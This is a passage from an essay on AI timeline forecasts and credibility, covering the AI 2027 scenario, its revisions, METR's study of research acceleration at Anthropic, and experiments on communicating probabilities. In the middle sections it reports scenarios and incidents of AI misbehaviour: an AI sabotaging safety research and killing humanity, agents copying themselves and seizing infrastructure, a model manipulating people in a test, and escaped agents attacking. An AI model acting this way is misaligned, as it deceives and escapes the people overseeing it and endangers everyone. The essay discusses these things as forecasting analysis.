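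Luu also objects to Zitron's reasoning. Zitron based the claim about Meta partly on an outside company's estimate of Facebook's user numbers, although Meta's own figures showed no lasting fall. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Luu went through many more of Zitron's claims and found one wrong prediction after another. Luu had found in 2022 that well-known futurists such as Kurzweil were generally wrong too, so Luu isn't simply a supporter of AI forecasters.

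Other sceptics have done better. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, describes a check of 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence available in March 2026. Marcus did best when he criticized specific technical weaknesses of AI systems. His remark about Schmidt shows that someone who correctly identifies the flaws in current models can still misjudge what next year's models will do.

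### Jobs, AGI and catastrophe

Predictions of when AI will replace workers have mostly been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. The number of American radiologists has grown since then, according to the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*. In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla expected technology to replace 80% of what doctors did within a decade. Both underestimated how much of a job remains after a machine can do part of it, and how slowly hospitals change.

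In May 2025 Amodei made his best-known forecast about jobs, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. That period doesn't end until 2030. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd confirms that they were right. But they slightly underestimated AI use, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

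We can compare AGI forecasts with one another but not yet with the outcome. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060. A year later, the median in a similar survey was 2047. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Their median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. LEAP requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

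Experts whose forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were decades too late may well be making the same mistake about AGI. But Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how far good scores are from AGI, so accurate score predictions don't show whose AGI forecast is right.

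Very few forecasts of catastrophe have reached their deadlines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after. The archive counts this as false because 2023 has passed. But Vinge also said in the essay that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, so his wider range has not yet passed. Anthony Aguirre said, in a statement collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. His statement will be harder to grade because, if nothing dramatic happens by 2027, his supporters can say that people made the wrong decision without noticing.

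The evidence about dangerous abilities is slightly better. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many of them hadn't expected AI to give useful help to amateurs. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Forecasters who worry about AI may therefore underestimate how soon dangerous abilities will arrive and overestimate how soon the public will react.

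### Why being too late seldom costs as much

Simon made his forecast alone, in a sentence people can quote against him. The year 2054 is the median of a survey of more than 1,000 researchers, so no one person is embarrassed if it is wrong. People are also more likely to notice the error when a forecast runs too early than when it runs too late. If a predicted date passes quietly, the forecaster's error is the only news, but if AI solves a problem decades ahead of schedule, people talk about the solution.

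Someone who predicted that an AI achievement was decades away can also argue, once it happens, that it doesn't count. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median forecast of its 17 participants is December 2035. Such conditions are reasonable, but they can make a forecast that was too late seem right for years after most people would call it wrong.

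False alarms also lead to spending that someone has to justify. Roselyne Bachelot had to answer for millions of unused vaccine doses, but an official who buys few doses seems thrifty if no emergency follows. A forecaster who says AGI is thirty years away asks nobody to spend money or close a factory, so few people go back to check the forecast.

Some forecasters keep their audience after being wrong in either direction because that audience has other reasons to listen. Musk runs large companies, and investors can make money with him even when his dates are wrong. Zitron's readers enjoy what Longreads (2025), recommending a Wired profile of him, called the "promise of some great comeuppance for the industry". Longreads wrote this nearly a year after the talk about Meta, but before most of the revenue figures Luu used. AI safety researchers give their audience fewer other reasons to listen,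 since most of them ask the public to trust their judgement about something it can't see.

Being too late hurts forecasters when a disaster follows. Eli Zeira, who told Israel's leaders in October 1973 that war was unlikely, lost his post the next year after an official inquiry blamed him.

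## The AI 2027 forecast and its reception, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* is the best-known dated warning about AI and the closest thing to a direct test of how such a warning affects credibility. The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and newspapers reported this as a retreat. In 2026 they moved the dates earlier, and by November they thought the decisive year would probably be 2027 after all.

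### The scenario and its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the AI 2027 scenario on April 3, 2025. Lifland tells the story in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that improves at programming until, in early 2027, it can do nearly all the company's coding. China steals the model. The AI takes over the research too, and by the end of the year it is far better than any person at every mental task and has acquired goals of its own. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design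 and keep control, with a good deal of luck.

AI 2027 describes 2028 and 2029 as fairly comfortable years for most people, because the AI waits to kill humanity until its robots and factories can run without human help. Many people remember the forecast as saying that AI will kill everyone in 2027. Even if the scenario came true exactly, much of the public could reach January 2028 believing that the forecast had failed.

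All five authors thought the single most likely year for the key milestone, a "superhuman coder", was around 2027, and each gave at least about a 20% chance that it would arrive by then. Their median estimates were later and differed a good deal. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research supplement on dates, defines a superhuman coder as AI good and efficient enough that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

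| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, lead author | Early 2028 | Not given |
| Lifland, co-author | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic, who worked only on the supplement | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three outside forecasters | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

One of the two models behind these dates extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. In early 2025 the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 250 working hours, or about a month and a half, which is 1,000 times as long and so takes ten doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, the doublings would end in December 2028. If each took 10% less time than the one before, they would end in August 2027, 16 months earlier. Nobody could check in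 2025 which assumption was right, and the two forecasters considered them about equally likely. The full model also adjusted for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

Lifland told AXRP that two outside critics, a reader named Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal, had pointed out real problems, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. By May 2025 Lifland's corrections had moved one model's median from 2027 to 2029 and the other's from 2028 to 2030. The authors later found a programming error that had made one model's date about nine months too early.

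### The argument over the title

AI 2027 kept 2027 as the year in its story even after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland has explained that changing the year would have taken a lot of work after more than a year on the project, and that 2027 still seemed about as justified as 2028.

Yudkowsky thought the title "AI 2027" gave up credibility in 2027 for the sake of "pretending to be a prophet". He also thought the authors were gaining attention at the expense of people who behaved more cooperatively. He didn't tell them this before publication because he didn't expect it to have any effect.

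Kokotajlo was surprised. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on for advice, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that a complaint would have changed the title. He remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he checked the team's naming survey, he found that he had ranked it third, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". With hindsight he thought only that title would have been better than *AI 2027*, though its proposed web address also contained the year.

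Another participant told him not to worry. If AI had plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the title against him, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This seems right about the extremes but leaves out the cases in between. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2029 after two fairly quiet years, "AI 2029" would look prescient, but critics would have had two years to mock "AI 2027".

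Lifland was more worried. He sympathized with the concern, similar to Toner's, that the team would lose a lot of credibility if superhuman coders didn't arrive by 2027. When a critic suggested that in 2028 people might take AI alignment about as seriously as they took the 2012 apocalypse in 2013, Lifland called this "a very reasonable concern". He conceded that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the launch, or taken the time to move the story to a later year.

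He said this was partly because the authors had expected far fewer readers and had put more effort into attracting an audience than into considering what would happen if they got a huge one. He told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the name had helped fix people's attention on the date. The attention was also valuable. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, and Lifland thinks people who come to AI safety through it have a clearer picture of the danger than they might have got elsewhere.

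The critic didn't think more disclaimers would have helped. The scenario already had plenty, but its footnotes, graphs and month-by-month detail convinced readers that it was the product of an exact science. Later events support the critic. On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's opening page saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only their most likely year. Less than two months later, several newspapers misreported this despite the note.

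### The dates move later

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 at publication and moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025. In November he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. It moved to 2035 in November. The team published a new model at the end of December, and in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030.

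The most likely year moved less. In the AXRP interview, recorded in early 2026, Lifland put it at around 2028 or 2029 for both himself and Kokotajlo, and thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

The Guardian's headline was *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in the coverage. Some articles confused the old mode with newer medians and implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was showing results based on Lifland's more cautious assumptions, which made the delay look even longer.

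The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates first. The newspapers were right about the direction of the change, since both men had moved their medians later by more than two years.

The headlines covered Kokotajlo's move to a date three years later, but their readers would not have known that his date had come about forty years closer over eight years. Judging by the probabilities he gave at the time, his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, around 2050 in early 2020, about 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022.

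### Marking their own work

In February 2026 the AI 2027 team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

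AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $18 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than its fictional counterpart in the scenario.

The 65% figure depends partly on the team's decision to average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The clearest example of how much the method matters is time horizons, because the team's published graph of their expected growth contained an error. Real progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve on the graph, but at 104% when measured against a typical curve from the model the graph was supposed to illustrate. Forecasters who grade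 themselves have a motive to choose a flattering figure, but the headline figure here was one of the harsher ones available.

By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. In August the team put it at 70% to 90%.

### The dates move earlier

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had reached an annual sales rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

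Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. That is a large share of the revision to base on one person's impression of a model, although the impression may well have been accurate.

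| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Early 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The automated coder is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

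In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method that doesn't rely on time horizons. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and would have to reach 19, for a total speed of 20 times normal, before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts that point in May 2028.

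The new method, the old one and a third based on revenue gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the starting figure was very uncertain. A METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at four times.

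### The estimate that surprised the model

On November 5, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before and that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change. They tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

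Five days later Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8), assuming that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and that the causes multiply. By their calculation, the scenario doesn't reach that speed until about five months later. Real progress had lagged well behind the scenario in February, but on this measure it was now ahead.

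In August their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Under those settings, programmers would be working roughly twice as fast in August and, with the gain doubling every five months, about 2.5 times as fast in November. But overall progress speeds up by much less, because someone still has to decide which experiments to run, and computers take time to run them. For Anthropic's overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI had to be helping programmers far more than Kokotajlo assumed, or helping with the rest of the research as well. The authors considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion about where the model had gone wrong.

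When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and a measurement indicates that it happened, the measurement may be wrong. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

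Lifland and his co-authors mostly accepted the estimate. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median was later when they also required a match with the slower pace in May 2026. Several simpler calculations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These agree fairly well, but several use Anthropic's figures, so they could all be wrong together.

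All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They think companies are not on track to align such systems and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

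This forecast puts more of their reputation at risk than the original did. In April 2025 Lifland gave a superhuman coder perhaps a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He now thinks a harder milestone is more likely than not by the same date. If he means 60%, a miss would lower a listener's trust from 50% to 29% under the earlier assumptions about alarmists, compared with 45% after a missed 20% forecast.

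### The warnings of November 2026

Other people drew similar conclusions from METR's study. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That week Anthropic had said, in a filing for its planned public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra thought it already had. People who regard AI warnings as advertising will notice that the company was about to sell shares and also controlled which evidence the public saw. However, METR's researchers, who don't work for Anthropic, saw what was redacted.

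Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the scenario Christiano fears, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it, copies itself onto computers elsewhere, takes over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the government. According to Patel's summary, which appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to do this will exist within a year if nobody slows down, which means he thinks it probably won't. He also stressed that the timing was highly uncertain, but few people who saw a headline about superintelligence arriving "as soon as next year" will have learned that.

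Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the evidence pointed to earlier dates, but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and wouldn't be shocked if one hadn't arrived by the end of 2028. He also thought people should have revised their forecasts months before they did, since AI companies had been describing this acceleration for some time. He asked what anyone had expected METR to find.

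At the end of November, Kokotajlo discussed the future with Ege Erdil, one of the critics who had called Yudkowsky and Soares's case unfalsifiable. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't very important, since even a 20% chance warranted a serious plan.

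Because of this gap, someone who had trusted the two men equally should favour Erdil by at least 8 to 5 if 2028 ends without such AI. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Within 13 months, we should learn a good deal about how well both men forecast.

### Looking for the cost

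The clearest early sign of damage to credibility was the disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users missed the warmer manner of the previous model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back within days. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made it seem less capable on its first day. METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at a little over two hours, close to the existing trend, so the disappointment had more to do with expectations than with a slowdown in progress.

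David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan nevertheless treated the release as a refutation. Sacks argued that the pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models were close together. But in *AI 2027* the take-off does not happen until 2027, and before then OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind it. For mid-2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had described AI agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, with social media full of stories about tasks they had bungled, so a disappointing product that summer was consistent with the scenario. Sacks had a better case against the scenario's pace, which was too fast for 2025.

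Two senior officials declared the warning a failure more than a year before its predicted date. But politicians remained interested in regulating advanced AI, which suggests that the officials may not have spoken for a lasting change in opinion. The month after they spoke, California's governor signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

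The White House, whose officials had dismissed the warnings a year earlier, also changed its position. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments, which are weak compared with a law. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

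The public was worried as well. In October 2026 AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia apparently didn't think voters were tired of the subject. Nextgov reported that he used his victory speech in November to attack Silicon Valley leaders who dig bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction".

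### Why this is not a clean test

None of this shows that missed dates are harmless, mainly because *AI 2027* hasn't missed its date. The public has seen a disappointing product, some headlines about a delay, and then, less than a year later, a revision back to 2027. People who had begun to dismiss the forecast had little time to act on their doubts before that revision.

Several other events between August 2025 and the autumn of 2026 could each have raised support for regulation by more than a discredited forecast lowered it. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that in March Anthropic found its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that one of the company's models later manipulated people during a security test. Other events included the attacks by OpenAI's escaped agents and Coxon's warning, and data centres and jobs had also become political issues. Support might have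 been even higher if nobody had put 2027 in a title, but there is no way to test this.

The laws and polls also don't show whether people trust those who warn about AI. Someone can fear AI and want it regulated, yet still think Kokotajlo is a crank. The poll questions were about AI itself. The state laws cover harms that don't depend on when AGI arrives, and legislators were working on some of the laws before GPT-5 came out.

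A pollster could get better evidence by asking the same people, before the end of 2026 and again in early 2028, how much they trust AI safety researchers, including those who never gave a date. If 2027 passes without the predicted emergency and trust falls most among people who had heard of the forecast, that would be good evidence of a cry-wolf effect. If trust in the researchers who gave no date also falls, that would be evidence of spillover.

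## Whether stating probabilities protects credibility

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published probabilities alongside their story, but some newspapers muddled them and many readers remembered only the year in the title. People who want to avoid this but still give dates have proposed several ways of attaching probabilities to them. A probability should protect a forecaster from listeners who hear and understand it, but it can't protect her from headlines that omit it or critics who think she made it up. Evan Hubinger faced both problems in September 2026.

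### One belief, stated two ways

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds the following view of when AGI will arrive.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 12% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 22% | 76% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 100% |

Her most likely year for AGI is 2027 and her median is 2030, but she gives an 82% chance that 2027 will pass without AGI. The middle half of her probability runs from mid-2028 to late 2035, which excludes her most likely year.

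She could tell the public, "AGI is coming in 2027," or she could give AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 54% by the end of 2030 and 76% by the end of 2035. Suppose listeners take the first statement to mean that she is 90% sure. As in the earlier examples, they start out thinking she is equally likely to be calibrated or an alarmist, and an alarmist's predictions come true 2% of the time. Their trust in January 2028 should then be as follows.

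| What she said | Trust if 2027 was quiet | Trust if AGI arrived in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI is coming in 2027" | 9% | 98% |
| "An 18% chance by the end of 2027" | 46% | 90% |

If she named the deadline, she would gain 8 points of trust in the unlikely case and lose 37 in the likely one. She would also mislead people, because she doesn't believe the deadline herself.

Stating probabilities won't spare her all embarrassment. With 2027 ruled out, she has to divide each remaining chance by 0.82. The chance for 2028 rises from 15% to 18%, so she is again giving 18% to the year ahead and calling it the most likely. If she spread her 22% evenly over 2031 to 2035, her median moves from 2030 to 2032, although she has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in 2027. A reporter could truthfully write that she had pushed her AGI forecast back by two years.

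### Ranges, several dates and regular revisions

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should plan with a whole probability distribution. He thinks neither a single date nor a debate between "short" and "long" timelines is enough to plan with, because nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down. He would spread the probability over several decades, and he notes that even people known for short timelines usually leave a sizeable chance of a much later arrival.

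Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. But he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He would hedge immediately against an early arrival and also prepare for a late one, when the world may look very different. A movement can divide this work among its members, since one person can't do all of it.

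A full distribution is hard to fit into a sentence, so most forecasters shorten it to a median and perhaps a range. One reader of Ord's essay complained that even careful people in the field talk as though the median were the estimate. When forecasters give a range, a confident upper end works as a deadline. In February 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI would amount to a country of geniuses in a datacentre possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The word "possibly" protects him if the early dates pass, but if "almost certainly" means 95% and 2030 ends without such AI, a listener's trust in him should fall from 50% to 5% under the same assumptions.

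The invented forecaster's three probabilities, for 2027, 2030 and 2035, are probably the best short summary of her forecast. They fit in one sentence, nobody can confuse a mode with a median, and anyone can check each one when its date comes. They also make it harder for her to choose whichever figure suits the occasion. If she instead gave a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030, she could mention 2027 when she wants attention and 2030 when answering a critic.

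Revising on a fixed schedule would make the January 2028 news less awkward. If the forecaster had said a year earlier that a quiet 2027 would move her median to 2032, she would have correctly predicted the change. The AI Futures Project has come close to this by publishing updates every few months in 2026, though it didn't announce beforehand how a quiet period would change its dates.

Forecasters should also write down their reasons at the time. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland published his median dates for AGI going back to 2021. His median was around 2060 then and 2031 by April 2025. He has forgotten exactly why he made two of the revisions in between, which together brought the date forward by about 15 years. Few forecasters are open enough to publish such a history, but Lifland's shows that old dates are much less useful without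 the reasoning behind them.

Scored track records are the most demanding proposal. If no emergency occurs in 2027, the invented forecaster's 18% earns a Brier score of 0.03, while a 90% forecast would earn 0.81. One score is very little evidence of her skill, since a forecast of 0% would have scored slightly better. She needs dozens of forecasts that can be scored soon, on matters such as test results, company revenue and the number of serious incidents. Even a good record on these wouldn't settle whether to believe her about AGI.

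### Conditions instead of years

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed tying action to what AI can do. Developers and governments would commit to having certain safeguards in place if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help from it.

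People who disagree about dates can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects such a model next year gets a promise of safeguards, while someone who thinks nobody will ever build one gives up almost nothing by agreeing. An uneventful 2027 doesn't discredit either of them, because the commitment doesn't specify a date. Arguing without dates also avoids missed predictions, but an if-then commitment gives outsiders something to check.

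Timing matters again when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every five months and the safeguards take 20 months to build. The ability will grow sixteenfold in that time, so work on the safeguards has to start when it is at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. Choosing that starting point requires a forecast of how fast AI is improving, though not of the year it becomes dangerous. If the trigger is set too low, it becomes a false alarm. The Future Society's threshold of 10²³ computing operations had this problem, since a model that did no great harm had already passed it.

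People can also dispute whether the condition has been met. Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra, for example, disagreed about whether the company had already reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. A company that would have to delay a product once a threshold is met has a strong reason to say it hasn't been met. An if-then commitment therefore shifts the argument from dates to evidence, which is an improvement only if someone outside the company can see that evidence.

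### Volcanoes, floods and forest fires

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) reports three experiments on whether experts keep more credibility if they state a probability as a number. In each, an expert called an event unlikely and it then happened.

In one experiment, 291 people recruited online read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist warned that lava might travel 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the group, the volcanologist described this as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how much they trusted the information, on five-point scales. Then they learned that the lava had gone past 3.5 kilometres, and rated the volcanologist again.

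The volcanologist's credibility fell in every group, least when they had given only the number and most when they had said only "unlikely". Putting "unlikely" first and the number in brackets did significantly worse than the number alone. People also judged "20% likelihood" the least incorrect forecast and "unlikely" the most incorrect, even though all four groups had received roughly the same information.

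A likely reason is that people read "unlikely" as something close to "it won't happen". In related experiments, people saw a chart of how far floodwater might reach and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend ___ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond anything on the chart. When an expert says "unlikely" and means 20%, the audience may therefore hear 0%.

The other two experiments used a flood and a forest fire. In one, with 243 participants, an expert who said "20%" lost about as much credibility as one who said "10–30%", and both lost less than one who said "unlikely". In the other, with 246 participants, the loss did not differ significantly between 20%, 15–25% and 10–30%. An expert who is unsure of the exact probability could therefore give a range without clearly losing more credibility. The wording also made no reliable difference to how credible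 the expert seemed before the outcome, which suggests that giving a number does not reduce initial credibility.

The benefit may be limited to opinions about the expert. The forecast's format made no difference to whether people would evacuate the next time the volcano erupted, and little difference to what they would pay for insurance. In the last experiment, people who were worse with numbers marked the expert's credibility down more. Jenkins and colleagues were cautious about this result because the sample was fairly good with numbers. If it holds, the general public may not treat an 18% forecast fairly.

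These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because they concern the opposite mistake. The lava arrived after an expert had called it unlikely, as if a sceptic had called an AI disaster improbable and then seen one. When a predicted date is missed, people expected something that didn't happen. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, a poster by two of the same researchers (Jenkins and Harris, 2018), reports that numbers do not consistently have an advantage when the forecast gave a high probability. Lifland and his co-authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not in 2027, so numbers may protect their credibility less than they protected the volcanologist's.

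The poster also reports that words such as "unlikely" draw attention to an event not happening, while "a chance" draws attention to it happening, and that people judge a forecast more harshly when the outcome goes against the direction of the words. Someone who gives AGI an 18% chance in 2027 could truthfully say "there is a real chance of AGI next year" or "AGI probably won't arrive next year, though I give it 18%". If AGI didn't arrive, listeners would probably think worse of someone who had used the first wording, and if it did, of someone who had used the second. A forecaster who cares most about being heard in time may therefore still prefer the first wording, even though it is riskier.

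### Does admitting uncertainty lose people's trust?

Forecasters might avoid stating probabilities for fear of sounding uninformed. In 2020, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and three colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust, in five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw a figure with a numerical range, and others read a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly lowered their trust in the numbers and the source, mostly when it was expressed in words.

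These were mainly estimates of how things already stood, so readers of the BBC article would not see a prediction fail a year later. Forecasts of sea-level rise are closer to AI timelines. PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, describes a Stanford study in which Americans trusted climate scientists' predictions more when the scientists included a best case and a worst case. The benefit could disappear if the scientists also said that they didn't know exactly how climate change would unfold. Ord adds a similar caveat to his median of 2038, which is honest but may reduce trust in his forecast.

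Stanford's climate scientists and the British statisticians had established institutions and long records behind them. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, giving participants the probability of frost helped them more than reducing false alarms did, but they also saw the outcome of every forecast. A forecaster who gives a probability for AGI asks people to accept a kind of estimate they have never seen tested.

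Predicting a near date may also do little to make people act. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in 2024 and told some of them that experts expected very advanced AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The dates had small effects on people's worries about jobs and did not noticeably change their support for retraining or a basic income. The survey was about work rather than extinction, and reading one forecast is limited exposure. But if the difference between 2026 and 2060 has so little effect, campaigners who replace a deadline with a probability may lose less influence than they fear.

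### How the September warnings reached the public

Coxon gave no probability in his resignation post, but he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hubinger replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

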